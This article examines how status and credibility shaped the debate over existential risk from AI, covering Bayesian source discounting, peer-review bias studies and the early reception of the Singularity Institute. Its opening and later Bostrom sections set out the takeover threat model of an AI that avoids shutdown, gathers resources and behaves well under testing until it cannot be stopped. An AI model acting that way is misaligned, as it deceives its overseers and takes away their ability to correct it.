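# Status and credibility in the public debate over existential risk from AI

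## Status, credibility and the reasons to judge a claim by its source

An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Since about 2000, a growing number of people have warned that advanced artificial intelligence poses one. Their work belongs to the part of AI safety that deals with loss of control and extinction. AI safety as a whole is the research and advocacy that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Most of the earliest people to give this warning held no post in AI research, while some of the later ones are among its most decorated scientists. Audiences have treated the two groups very differently, although the core argument changed much less than the people making it did.

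The argument for existential risk from AI starts with companies' attempts to build systems that outperform people at most intellectual work, including planning, persuasion and AI research itself. Developers train these systems by rewarding behaviour they like, and cannot yet verify what goals this training produces. If those goals differ from what people want, the argument goes, the system would still have reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, since both would help it achieve almost any goal. A system more capable than its overseers might succeed at both, and people would have no second chance after losing control on that scale. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer who co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made early versions of the argument. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, took it up in the 2010s. Geoffrey Hinton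 and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award (computing's highest honour) for their work on neural networks, came to support it later. Yann LeCun, who shared that award with them, rejects the argument, and many other researchers dispute one or more of its steps.

### Being heard, being believed, being acted on

Status is a person's or group's rank in the esteem of a given audience, so a writer can rank high among the readers of an internet forum and low among professors of computer science. Credibility is how far an audience takes a speaker's word as evidence, and it depends on how expert, honest and well-meaning the speaker seems. The two usually go together, but not always. An obscure bridge inspector has much less status than a film star but more credibility on metal fatigue. A source discount is a reduction in the attention or belief a claim receives because of who makes it.

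A warning can fail at three successive stages: nobody hears it, those who hear it don't believe it enough to raise the odds they give to the danger, or nobody with money or authority acts on it. High status helps at each stage. It makes an editor more likely to open the manuscript, a reporter to return the call, or a minister to take the meeting. Once people are listening, they treat status as a substitute for evidence they cannot examine. Status also gives officials an excuse if they act on the warning and turn out to be wrong, since following a Nobel laureate's advice is easier to defend than following a blogger's. But status can backfire. When the head of an AI company warns about the company's own products, the warning easily gets attention, but many listeners dismiss it as marketing.

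A warning can win over prominent people and still fail to reach the public. *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, a 2026 Palladium magazine essay on predictions of technological doom, describes two earlier scares. In the later nineteenth century, British intellectuals worried that coal would run out and industrial civilization would end with it. They had standing and discussed the matter openly, but the wider public hardly noticed. After the First World War, nearly every commentator in the West feared that ever deadlier weapons would end civilization, and this time statesmen responded with the League of Nations and the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the building of warships. The essay attributes the difference to experience, since millions of people had just lived through industrial war. Events sometimes persuade an audience regardless of who gave the warning.

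### When the source is evidence

Suppose a listener puts the chance that some new technology is catastrophically dangerous at 1%, and then hears a warning about it. How far should the figure rise? It depends on how often this source warns when the danger is real (its hit rate) and how often it warns when there is none (its false-alarm rate). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines them:

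chance of danger, given the warning = (prior × hit rate) ÷ (prior × hit rate + (1 − prior) × false-alarm rate)

Two imaginary sources make the point. It is easiest to follow with 10,000 technologies, of which 100 are dangerous.

| Source | Warns when danger is real | Warns when there is none | Correct warnings | False alarms | Chance of danger after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 10% | 80 | 990 | about 7.5% |
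| Alarmist | 95% | 80% | 95 | 7,920 | about 1.2% |

The alarmist misses fewer real dangers than the careful source does, and the alarmist's warning is still nearly worthless, because it would probably have come anyway. Only the ratio of the two rates counts. For the careful source the ratio is 8, so a warning multiplies the odds of danger by eight; for the alarmist it is about 1.2. (The alarmist's silence, on the other hand, is quite informative. It takes the listener from 1% down to about 0.25%.)

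A listener can discount a claim because of its source without being a snob. Someone who cannot examine a claim directly has to rely on other evidence, and a speaker's training, track record and financial interests all bear on how often that speaker raises false alarms. Status should count only to the extent that it tracks this rate. Nobody has measured the rate for a danger without precedent, so the listener has to guess, and the speaker's status is the easiest cue to use, whether or not it predicts anything.

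If a second careful source independently gives the same warning, the odds multiply by eight again and the chance of danger reaches about 39%. The repetition adds much less if the second speaker merely read the first one's essays or is paid by the same funder. A long list of signatures can therefore be weaker evidence than agreement between two people who reached their views independently.

Belief and action also have different thresholds. A listener who puts the risk at 7.5% still thinks the technology is probably safe, but few people would board an aircraft with a 7.5% chance of crashing, or even a 1.2% chance. Sceptics can fairly reply that if the public acts on every small probability of enormous harm, its money will go to whoever describes the greatest harm. That is a reason to care a good deal about whether the probability is nearer to 1.2% or 7.5%, and therefore about the source of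 the estimate.

### The record of failed apocalypses

The strongest support for discounting warnings about AI is the record of earlier warnings about technology. Palladium lists predictions that nuclear war would kill everyone, that pollution and the exhaustion of resources would leave a wasteland, that overpopulation would bring mass starvation and the collapse of society, and that global warming would make the planet too hot for human life. Civilization has survived. On this account, "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply", and fear of AI is the latest product to meet that demand.

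The essay also claims that popular fear of technological doom is a recent habit. Medieval millenarian movements expected Christ and a perfected world. The Industrial Revolution produced no such popular dread, and neither did the trains and electric lights of the decades after 1860. People began to feel it after the First World War, and have since feared one technology after another. If that is right, modern Western societies predict doom at a steady rate whatever the facts are, as the alarmist in the table does. A listener would then learn almost nothing about AI from hearing that many people fear it.

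The record is weaker evidence than it first appears, though it still carries a fair amount of weight. It has five entries, counting the fear of new weapons between the wars. Laplace's rule of succession, a textbook method for estimating the chance of something that has never yet happened, gives 1 in 7 after five misses. That shouldn't be taken as an estimate for AI, since the rule starts from complete ignorance, but it shows that five misses alone cannot push a probability close to zero. Some of the five are also not clear misses. The nuclear arsenals still exist, and Palladium itself credits the interwar forecasters who expected the bombing of cities with having foreseen its shape, even if they overrated what it would achieve. The popular versions also often went well beyond what specialists claimed. Climate scientists as a body never forecast an uninhabitable planet, so the public's false-alarm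 rate is a poor guide to theirs.

Two distortions make the record of past warnings look worse than it should. Nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so no such prediction could ever be confirmed. Failed forecasts of famine or social collapse still count in full, because those events would have left plenty of witnesses. A warning that people act on can also look like a false alarm afterwards. The worst forecasts about ozone did not come true, partly because governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

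The claim about cultural demand is harder to answer, because it does not depend on how many cases there are. But cultural demand explains only why a fear becomes popular, not why a handful of people worked on a danger for years while the public ignored them, as the Victorians did with coal and the first AI safety advocates did after 2000. A listener who takes the theory seriously should therefore discount the fear's popularity heavily and the original argument less. Palladium concedes something close to this when it says that each prediction has its own internal reasoning, which readers should evaluate apart from the trend.

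### Testimony and argument

In the application of Bayes' rule above, a warning is testimony, so the listener learns only that a certain person is alarmed. But the people who warn about AI mostly give reasons too, and a listener can check those reasons regardless of who states them. A proof is equally valid whether it comes from an unknown clerk or a professor. A listener who really had checked every step would learn nothing more from the speaker's name.

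Hardly anyone can check every step of the argument for existential risk from AI. Any patient reader can assess some steps, such as the claim that resources are useful for almost any aim. Others rest on years of technical judgement, such as what training produces in a neural network, or on forecasts that nobody can verify yet. Most listeners have to take somebody's word for those steps. The speaker's honesty matters even where the logic is plain, because a skilful advocate can offer only sound considerations and still leave out an important one. It is therefore reasonable to discount an argument somewhat for its source, as with testimony, but the discount should shrink as the listener checks more of the argument.

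Ignoring an argument because of its source is more dangerous than doubting it for the same reason. Someone who hears an argument and doubts it can change their mind when better evidence turns up, but someone who never read it has no way to discover that ignoring it was a mistake. Editors and ministers can't read everything, and sorting by source is often the only practical method, but they get very little feedback about the good arguments they reject this way.

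Academic peer review is a good place to look for evidence of how well people separate an argument from its author when they actually read it. The reviewers are experts, they have the full text, and their job is to assess the work on its merits.

### What expert judges do with a famous name

The sociologist Robert Merton named the suspected bias in his 1968 paper *The Matthew Effect in Science*, after the verse in Matthew's Gospel in which whoever has will receive more. He argued that eminent scientists get more credit than little-known ones for comparable work, and that their papers are more visible to colleagues. His evidence came largely from Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, and he later admitted that she should have been his co-author, which makes the paper a fair example of the effect. One laureate told her that the world "tends to give the credit to already famous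 people", and Merton thought such testimony was stronger because it came from people who had benefited. *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* retells a prediction by the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane about rice experiments that his student S. K. Roy had carried out. Because Roy had no doctorate, Haldane expected colleagues to conclude that "either the research is no good, or I did it". Credit also brings posts and resources, which make further credit easier to get.

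Merton's cases do not rule out the possibility that famous scientists' work really is better, in ways that an outsider cannot see. Ruling that out requires holding the work constant and changing the name. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) did this with a finance manuscript that had two real authors, both at Chapman University. Vernon Smith had won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations, while Sabiou Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. The *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited some 3,300 researchers to review the manuscript, and the experimenters varied whether these researchers saw Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name. No draft had appeared online, so the researchers could not find out who wrote the manuscript by searching for it.

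The invitations tested whether an author's name affected researchers' willingness to review the paper. Among researchers who replied, 38.5% agreed when the email named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. Smith's fame therefore helped at this stage, but the gap between naming the obscure Inoua and naming nobody was small enough to be chance.

Reviewers judged the manuscript more favourably when it carried Smith's name. The experimenters compared only reviewers whose invitation had carried no name, so that the name could not have influenced who volunteered. Of those who then saw Smith's name on the manuscript, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw Inoua's. Some 59% of Smith's reviewers wanted to accept the paper outright or after minor changes, compared with 10% of Inoua's. Huber and colleagues published the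 results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

The detailed ratings are more troubling than the verdicts, which might reflect a reasonable decision to give a laureate's paper the benefit of the doubt. All the reviewers had the same tables and data, yet those who saw Smith's name also gave higher marks to the manuscript's organization and to its figures and tables, and those who saw Inoua's name were less inclined than those who saw no name to agree that the data supported the conclusions. Well-cited reviewers were no less susceptible than the rest. In principle anyone can check an argument regardless of who makes it, but here the name seems to have changed what reviewers found when they checked.

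The study used one manuscript at one journal, and Smith and Inoua are about as far apart in rank as two economists can be. Huber and colleagues also found that reviewers who took on the paper knowing that Inoua had written it were milder than those who learned his name afterwards. When this self-selection is included, Inoua's disadvantage against fully anonymous review is no longer statistically significant, but Smith's advantage remains.

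*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes an experiment at a computer science conference on web search and data mining. Reviewers were split at random into a single-blind group, who knew who the authors were, and a double-blind group, where neither side knew the other. Most of the 500 papers got two reviewers from each group. The single-blind reviewers were more likely to favour a paper by a famous author (the odds rose by a factor of 1.63), from one of the top 50 universities (1.58) or from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook (2.10). For a paper with an even chance, a factor of 1.63 means going from 50% to about 62%. Names also influenced which papers reviewers bid to read. The single-blind group asked for about 20 papers each and the double-blind group for about 25, and the single-blind bids leaned somewhat towards top institutions.

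These figures are less reliable than they look. Tomkins and colleagues used the double-blind reviewers' scores to separate a paper's quality from the fame of its source. Those scores were noisy, and two such reviewers of the same paper agreed only weakly (a correlation of 0.38). If papers from top universities really are somewhat better, the noisy scores capture only part of the difference, and the statistical test counts the rest as an effect of the university's name. In *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019) showed by simulation that under plausible conditions the test can give a false positive half the time or more, although its nominal error rate is 5%. They said explicitly that they had neither proved nor disproved the bias itself. The conference had by then switched to double-blind review.

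Older experiments mostly point in the same direction. Tomkins and colleagues recount the best-known one, in which Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci resubmitted twelve articles to the psychology journals that had already published them, under invented names and institutions. Editors or reviewers recognized three. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, often for serious flaws in method. But nobody tested how the articles would have fared a second time under their real authors' names, and some might have been rejected anyway. When a leading AI conference sent some submissions through two parallel committees, the results implied that a second committee would have accepted only 38–64% of the papers that the first accepted. In Rebecca Blank's trial with 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review*, reviewers' knowing who the authors were made no significant difference for those at the top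 or bottom institutions, and helped those outside academia. But *Prestige over merit* (2025), which surveys this literature, ranks institutional prestige as the most consistently documented advantage of an author's identity.

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), an AI research conference, publishes its reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones. Review is double-blind, but authors may post a preprint first, which reviewers can look up. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared papers with and without an early preprint among more than 18,000 submissions. Ratings rose with the authors' institutional rank in both groups, but more steeply when a preprint had revealed their names. The extra effect was small, at most about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale across the whole range of reputation, and it mainly affected papers near the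 line between acceptance and rejection. The comparison is observational, and nobody knows which reviewers looked up the preprints.

In *Bias at the Borderline*, Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026) asked whether favouring prestige was a mistake. They studied 10,416 borderline submissions to the same conference, where a senior "area chair" decides. At equal reviewer scores, the acceptance rate was 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower for papers without an author from a top-25 institution. The gap was 3.4 points where a preprint had revealed who wrote the paper and 0.2 where none had. If area chairs were holding outsiders to a higher standard, outsiders' accepted papers should later do better than other accepted papers, because only the stronger ones would have got through. Their rejected papers should also do better than other rejected papers. Ibrahim and colleagues found no reliable sign of either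 across 27 tests, on outcomes such as citations, novelty and where the rejected papers eventually appeared.

They cautiously suggest that the chairs may have used prestige as a rough and fairly accurate guess at quality. That would be a reasonable kind of source discount, but the conference's rules still forbid it. A guess that is accurate on average can be wrong about an unknown author who has written an unusually good paper, and it is harder to justify when the chair could have judged the paper by reading it more closely.

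The 42-point swing in finance is much larger than the gap of a point or two at ICLR. Part of the difference must be that the finance reviewers saw a Nobel laureate's name in plain view, whereas ICLR reviewers may not have looked up an affiliation. The ICLR results also suggest that names matter most when the merits leave the judge undecided. The case for x-risk from AI leaves many listeners undecided, with serious people on both sides and little direct evidence about systems that do not exist yet. Reporters and legislators also have less time than referees and no training in the subject, so it would be surprising if they relied on names less. Studies of peer review cannot show that they rely on names more, but a few experiments have since tested warnings about AI directly.

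### Who decides who is an expert

Listeners rarely judge a speaker's credibility alone, because other people are usually trying to influence their judgement. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, coined the term boundary work for scientists' practice of publicly crediting science with selected qualities that make a rival activity look like non-science. His main example is John Tyndall, a physicist and popular lecturer in Victorian London who wanted public money and authority for science and faced competition from the clergy and from practical engineers. Tyndall backed a proposal to test prayer by having the nation pray for the patients of one selected hospital and comparing the death rates before and after. No one ever ran the trial, but the proposal challenged clergymen on scientists' terms. It helped to present science as empirical and useful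 in the contest with the Church. In the contest with engineers, many of them self-taught men who had built the steam engines without any help from professors, it helped to present science as theoretical and pure. Gieryn concluded that the boundary has no fixed place and that scientists draw it where it best supports their claim to authority or resources. They stand to gain careers, funding and freedom from political interference, and to deny these to people they call pseudoscientists. The boundary can still be well placed, as it is when chemistry courses leave out alchemy. But when one camp tells the public that another camp's members are not real experts, as some researchers in AI ethics and AI safety have said of each other, it has an interest in being believed, and listeners need to discount its verdict for that reason.

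## The Singularity Institute without credentials, 2000–2014

For its first decade the Singularity Institute had no university backing, and its best-known thinker, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had no degree. Astral Codex Ten's *Practically a Book Review*, a later blog post about Yudkowsky's disputes with other safety researchers, describes early AI safety as "the hobbyhorse of a few weird transhumanists". (Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds.) The institute's aims were very ambitious for a charity that spent about half a million dollars a year. Yudkowsky and his colleagues wanted to work out how to give a superhuman AI goals that were good for people, a property they called Friendliness. They then hoped to build such an AI before anyone else built an unfriendly one.

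Yudkowsky made his case mostly on blogs. In late 2008 he argued at length with the economist Robin Hanson, who doubted that one AI project could improve its own software so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. Yudkowsky also wrote the Sequences, a very long series of essays on how to reason well, which became the core reading of the web forum LessWrong. His fan novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* attracted many mathematicians and programmers. Much of this writing had little to do with AI. The institute's leaders thought they couldn't do much research until they had more money and more mathematicians, and they hoped to find both among these readers. This writing gave Yudkowsky very high status on LessWrong but almost none among professors of AI.

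Because the institute's supporters argued in public, outsiders also saw their embarrassing moments. In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko speculated in a post that a future AI might punish people who had known it was possible but hadn't helped create it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject, which drew far more attention to it than the post would have got otherwise. "Roko's basilisk" was the first thing many people heard about the group, and it made the group sound like a cult, even though the case for existential risk from AI doesn't depend on Roko's idea.

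### The AAAI panel

AI researchers gave their most formal response in 2009. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main US scientific society for the field. He had set up a panel on the long-term future of AI, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun, and nobody from the Singularity Institute. After months of discussion by email and phone, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA.

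The chairs' interim report, Horvitz and Selman's *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), records "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design ever more intelligent successors. The panel was equally sceptical about a "coming singularity" and about large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. But it saw value in more research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems. Some members also wanted "intelligence explosion" to be better defined, so that researchers could study how likely one was.

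The group that dealt with these questions also suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. Horvitz and Selman explained little of this themselves. They said that AI had made "relatively graceful" progress, and that people in the field found its pace somewhat disappointing.

Their report is also a mild case of what Gieryn called boundary work. Horvitz and Selman contrasted a panel of experts with lay people, futurists and science-fiction authors. They named the inventor Ray Kurzweil as a spokesman for the utopian view, but traced the fear of catastrophe to popular novels and films. The panel did review earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, an idea that goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing during the Second World War. But the report does not indicate that anyone had argued seriously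 for the catastrophic version.

### Karnofsky's review

The most careful outside assessment came from GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends a few to donors. Some of its readers kept asking about the institute. In an earlier blog post, GiveWell (2010) had called it a shame that many people laughed off the risks of AI, but said that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors.

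Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-executive director, explained why at length in May 2012, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, commented on a draft. In his objections to the institute's arguments, Karnofsky doubted that Friendliness theory could make superhuman AI safe, though he did not claim that such an AI would be safe anyway. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if somebody switched on an AI after the institute had produced what it believed was an airtight argument that the AI's goals were good, even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked that argument. His reason was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. The argument might contain a mistake, or it might be sound but rest on a bad definition of safety, as happens with security proofs in cryptography.

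Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer design, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. An agent makes the same calculation and then acts on the result. Karnofsky argued that nearly all existing software could run as a tool, and that even a very intelligent tool would have no aims of its own and so no motive to deceive anyone. In his view, the institute was promoting the more dangerous design by concentrating on agents.

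Finally, he thought the institute's scenario was too specific. Specialized programs might transform the world before general AI arrived, making any theory written in 2012 useless. He compared some of the work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. He put little weight on the more familiar doubts about when such an AI would arrive, how powerful it would be and whether it would attack people. If those had been the only objections, he would have found the institute's case strong.

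Karnofsky had separate objections to the organization. The institute's approach was unproven, so he thought donors were betting on its staff. He complained that they had no clear measures of progress and published little. They also seemed to believe they reasoned better than other people, and he saw no evidence for this, such as successful businesses or major prizes. A theft in 2009 had cost the institute $118,803, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

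Karnofsky also objected that so few impressive people had endorsed the institute. He thought good arguments on such an important matter should have won over more of them. Supporters pointed to Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, but Karnofsky had found no public statement by either man agreeing with the institute's specific views, and he suspected from their talks that they did not share them.

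This complaint is the one most directly about status, and its force depends on how hard the institute had sought endorsements. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sound case of this importance had a 60% chance of winning a major endorsement by 2012, and an unsound one a 20% chance. Then 40% of sound cases and 80% of unsound ones would have none, so the lack of an endorsement would halve the odds that the case was sound. But Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's new executive director, said in his reply that it had not tried very hard to get any. If that lowers the chances to 10% and 5%, the lack of an endorsement reduces the odds by only about 5%. The complaint also risks being circular, because each prominent person may be waiting for another to endorse first.

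For a long time Karnofsky stayed out of the technical argument because he assumed that others were better qualified. He then read most of the Sequences, talked to people on both sides and decided that his objections held up. He offered to read an official reply of up to 50,000 words. He also rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation when the stakes were so high. The institute's leaders rejected it too, because they thought the chance was not tiny, but Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most supporters he met had relied mainly on it.

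### The replies and the reforms

Muehlhauser, who had seen a draft, conceded that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct, especially about past management, or incorrect but unanswered in the institute's writing. Yudkowsky argued in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that a very capable tool would have hidden dangers of its own. If it recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that would cure cancer, no human could check the reasoning. If its programmers scored it on how well its users' beliefs matched reality, it could score well by making forecasts that came true because people believed them. He concluded that building a safe tool would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent.

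He also pointed out that much software already acts without human approval, such as stock-trading programs and car engine controls. A systems administrator commenting under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* said that in his own work he would write a program to answer a question, then let it act by itself once it answered reliably. AI companies have since taken the same path, which counts against Karnofsky's expectation that tools would be the normal form of advanced AI, though it does not show that he was wrong to think them safer.

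The institute hardly defended its management. In the same comments, Yudkowsky wrote that he had lacked the ability to run the organization and had known it. Muehlhauser had no management experience either. He read what experts recommended, asked people who had solved the same problem, and did what they said. When he phoned the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

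Karnofsky can't take credit for many of the reforms, because they came before the review. The staff had already consolidated the bank accounts, had three or four people checking them regularly, and had published a strategic plan and monthly updates. They were also moving their rationality training into a separate organization. In 2013 the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) describes MIRI's research workshops, one of which had led to new work in mathematical logic, and Yudkowsky's plan to write up the open problems in Friendly AI. This work was closer to the narrow, checkable programme that Karnofsky had wanted.

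### Why the reception was cold

By the time the institute's warnings spread, AI had been through several rounds of hype and disappointment. In *Facing AI extinction*, a 2023 essay for New Scientist, the AI researcher David Krueger attributed the dismissal of the risk mainly to this history. When he entered the field about ten years earlier, he assumed that his colleagues had good reasons not to worry. He came to think that most of them had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded, and had narrowed their ambitions to specific tasks. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers took them for ignorant people worried about science fiction, though in his experience the researchers often did not know the arguments themselves.

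Disappointment with past progress explains the AAAI panel's views fairly well. Its members were as sceptical of Kurzweil's utopian predictions as they were of predictions of catastrophe, even though Kurzweil was a celebrated inventor. About five years later, in his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had felt no great urgency, and that the warnings had come from outside AI and seemed alarmist. He said a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machines were at last starting to see and hear. He did not mention that more distinguished people were now giving the warnings. But disappointment explains only why researchers thought powerful AI was far off, not why they were so comfortable about controlling it once it arrived.

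Yudkowsky had a different explanation, which he called "status regulation" in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He meant the urge to slap down anyone who claims more standing than they hold. His companion piece, *Hero Licensing* (2017), is an imaginary dialogue with a stranger who approaches him in 2010. Its title refers to the licence that people seem to demand before someone attempts anything important. On this view, a self-taught man who says that humanity's survival may depend on his research will irritate people before they have considered whether he is right. Unlike a source discount, this reaction would not depend on how likely he was to be right.

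In a 2011 exchange with Karnofsky published by GiveWell, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, who led Google's work on general AI, as telling developers to listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". The remark suggests that there was some annoyance to overcome and that Looks had overcome it. The leading AI textbook also gave three and a half pages to AI risk and Friendly AI. Karnofsky's request for prizes or business success was a reasonable one to make of people who say they reason unusually well, though it might look like requiring a credential before listening to them.

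In a 2017 review of *Inadequate Equilibria*, Bayesian Investor called status regulation plausible but hard to detect. The theory is also convenient for Yudkowsky, because it lets him treat every rejection as evidence of somebody else's bias. Karnofsky had complained in 2012 that the institute tended to blame its critics' reasoning instead of sharpening its own arguments.

The simplest explanation is that the arguments were weak, or that the institute had never written them up in a form that researchers read. Muehlhauser had partly admitted this. When the ideas did appear in academic form, academics responded. The philosopher David Chalmers's article on the singularity drew 26 contributions to a symposium, which he answered in *The Singularity: A Reply*. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) argued that human values are complex and hard to specify. Their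 chapter appeared in a scholarly volume that also reprinted Horvitz and Selman's report. But Chalmers was already one of the best-known living philosophers, so it is unclear how much of the response to his article was due to academic publication and how much to his name. Weak arguments also cannot have put off the researchers who, by Krueger's account, did not know them.

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who had known Yudkowsky since about 2006, recalled in *Book Review* (2019) that he had thought AI risk a distraction from climate change, and that the "cultier aspects" of the community around LessWrong had repelled him. He gave four reasons for drawing closer: deep learning had progressed; research papers that he found interesting had appeared; he admired the blogger Scott Alexander, who made the community seem less like a cult; and he had made friends there during an online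 row about one of his own comments. He admitted that the row was not evidence about whether AI was dangerous. In 2019 he still did not know whether the risk was worth worrying about.

All three explanations predict that the reception would improve after about 2012, but for different reasons. Neural networks began to work, the institute turned to technical research, and Bostrom, who held an Oxford post, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. We therefore can't use the timing to choose between the explanations. For AI researchers, the history of hype has the best support, because a chair of the panel said that progress in the field had changed opinion. His remark that the warnings came from outside AI suggests that there was also a source discount. Nobody has shown that researchers went further and punished Yudkowsky for presumption.

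### Weirdness points

In *You have a set amount of "weirdness points". Spend them wisely* (2014), written for readers of LessWrong and effective altruists, Peter Hurford, who now writes as Peter Wildeford, argued that people resist a strange idea even when the evidence for it is strong, and that one strange trait makes the rest of a person seem strange too. He therefore advised speakers to look and sound normal in most respects and save their limited "weirdness points" for the one or two unusual views that matter most. Gwern, an independent writer, credits Hanson with similar earlier advice and adds that unconventional dress and language use up the same points. Hurford warned that his evidence was not especially strong, and he suggested market research to find out which of the movement's beliefs people found weird.

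By this standard, the institute had used up a lot of credibility, because newcomers to LessWrong encountered its warnings about AI catastrophe alongside transhumanism, a theory of superior reasoning and a Harry Potter fan fiction novel.

*The economy of weirdness* objects that odd views often divide an audience instead of putting everyone off equally. Suppose 1,000 people are listening and each odd view drives away half of the remaining listeners. After three views, only 125 are left. But if the same kind of person tends to like all three, most of the 500 who stayed for the first will stay for the others, and may like the speaker more each time. A speaker who needs a devoted minority then has little reason to hold back after the first odd opinion. For most of the years before 2014, the institute was looking for such a minority, a modest number of donors and mathematicians, and its strange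 mixture of interests probably helped to find them. That mixture was a poor way to approach a panel of AI professors, whom the institute could not choose and who had no reason to like the rest of its interests.

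## The dispute over what AI experts believe, 2014 to today

In July 2014 Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the fullest academic case yet that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Bostrom, who ran the university's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that a machine's intelligence does not determine its goals. A brilliant machine could still pursue something worthless, such as making as many paper clips as possible. While it was weak, it would have reason to behave well so that people would trust it with more power. It might act against them only once they could no longer stop it. If so, good behavior during testing would not prove a system safe. Yudkowsky had made much the same argument for years, but mostly on blogs.

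In August 2014 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. That December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Their warnings reached a very large audience, but neither man was an AI researcher, so people in the field could reply that those who understood the technology weren't worried. Hawking had written a newspaper article that spring with Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, but the headlines focused on Hawking.

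Andrew Ng, who had sat on the 2009 AAAI panel and was now chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known reply in March 2015. He said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. The joke implied that the problem was remote and that nobody could do useful work on it before knowing what advanced AI would look like, which was also one of Karnofsky's complaints in 2012. Russell later answered that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe there.

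The writer Ramez Naam published a list of AI researchers who doubted the danger, and Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* replied with a counter-list. Those on the counter-list had to work in AI, hold either a full professorship with highly cited papers or a respected post at a big company, and have made several strong statements about extreme risk or a coming singularity. These criteria excluded Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Scott Alexander, the blog's author, did not think the two lists showed a real controversy, because most of the sceptics also wanted a few people to start work on the problem.

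The two camps had already met on roughly those terms in January 2015, at a conference in Puerto Rico. The host was the Future of Life Institute, a new charity that the physicist Max Tegmark had founded with Jaan Tallinn and others. It invited AI researchers from universities and companies along with people who feared catastrophe, and kept reporters out. An open letter followed, with the undemanding principle that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Thousands of people signed, including Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel, and Yann LeCun, who still rejects the argument that AI could cause extinction. The letter did not mention extinction, so the signatures are poor evidence of how many researchers feared it. But they made safety research respectable to fund, and Musk gave $10 million for grants.

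### A poll about dates

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, set out to show with data that Bostrom's views differed from the field's. MIT Technology Review ran his article under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI led by Katja Grace, reports in *Etzioni 2016 survey* that AAAI had sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, a title the society gives for long and significant contributions to the field. The survey's only question was when "we" would achieve superintelligence, which it defined, following Bostrom, as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

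Eighty Fellows, or 41%, replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni described 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few of these experts saw a threat.

The magazine then published *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply by Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale. They pointed out that nobody had asked the Fellows about a threat. Russell had taken part in the poll and answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had in effect counted him among the unworried. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2060 can still be very frightened of it. Bostrom had written that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near, and he thought the experts he cited gave too little weight to late dates. Dafoe and Russell added that, by Etzioni's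 logic, we should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They suggested that the same replies could equally have led to the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

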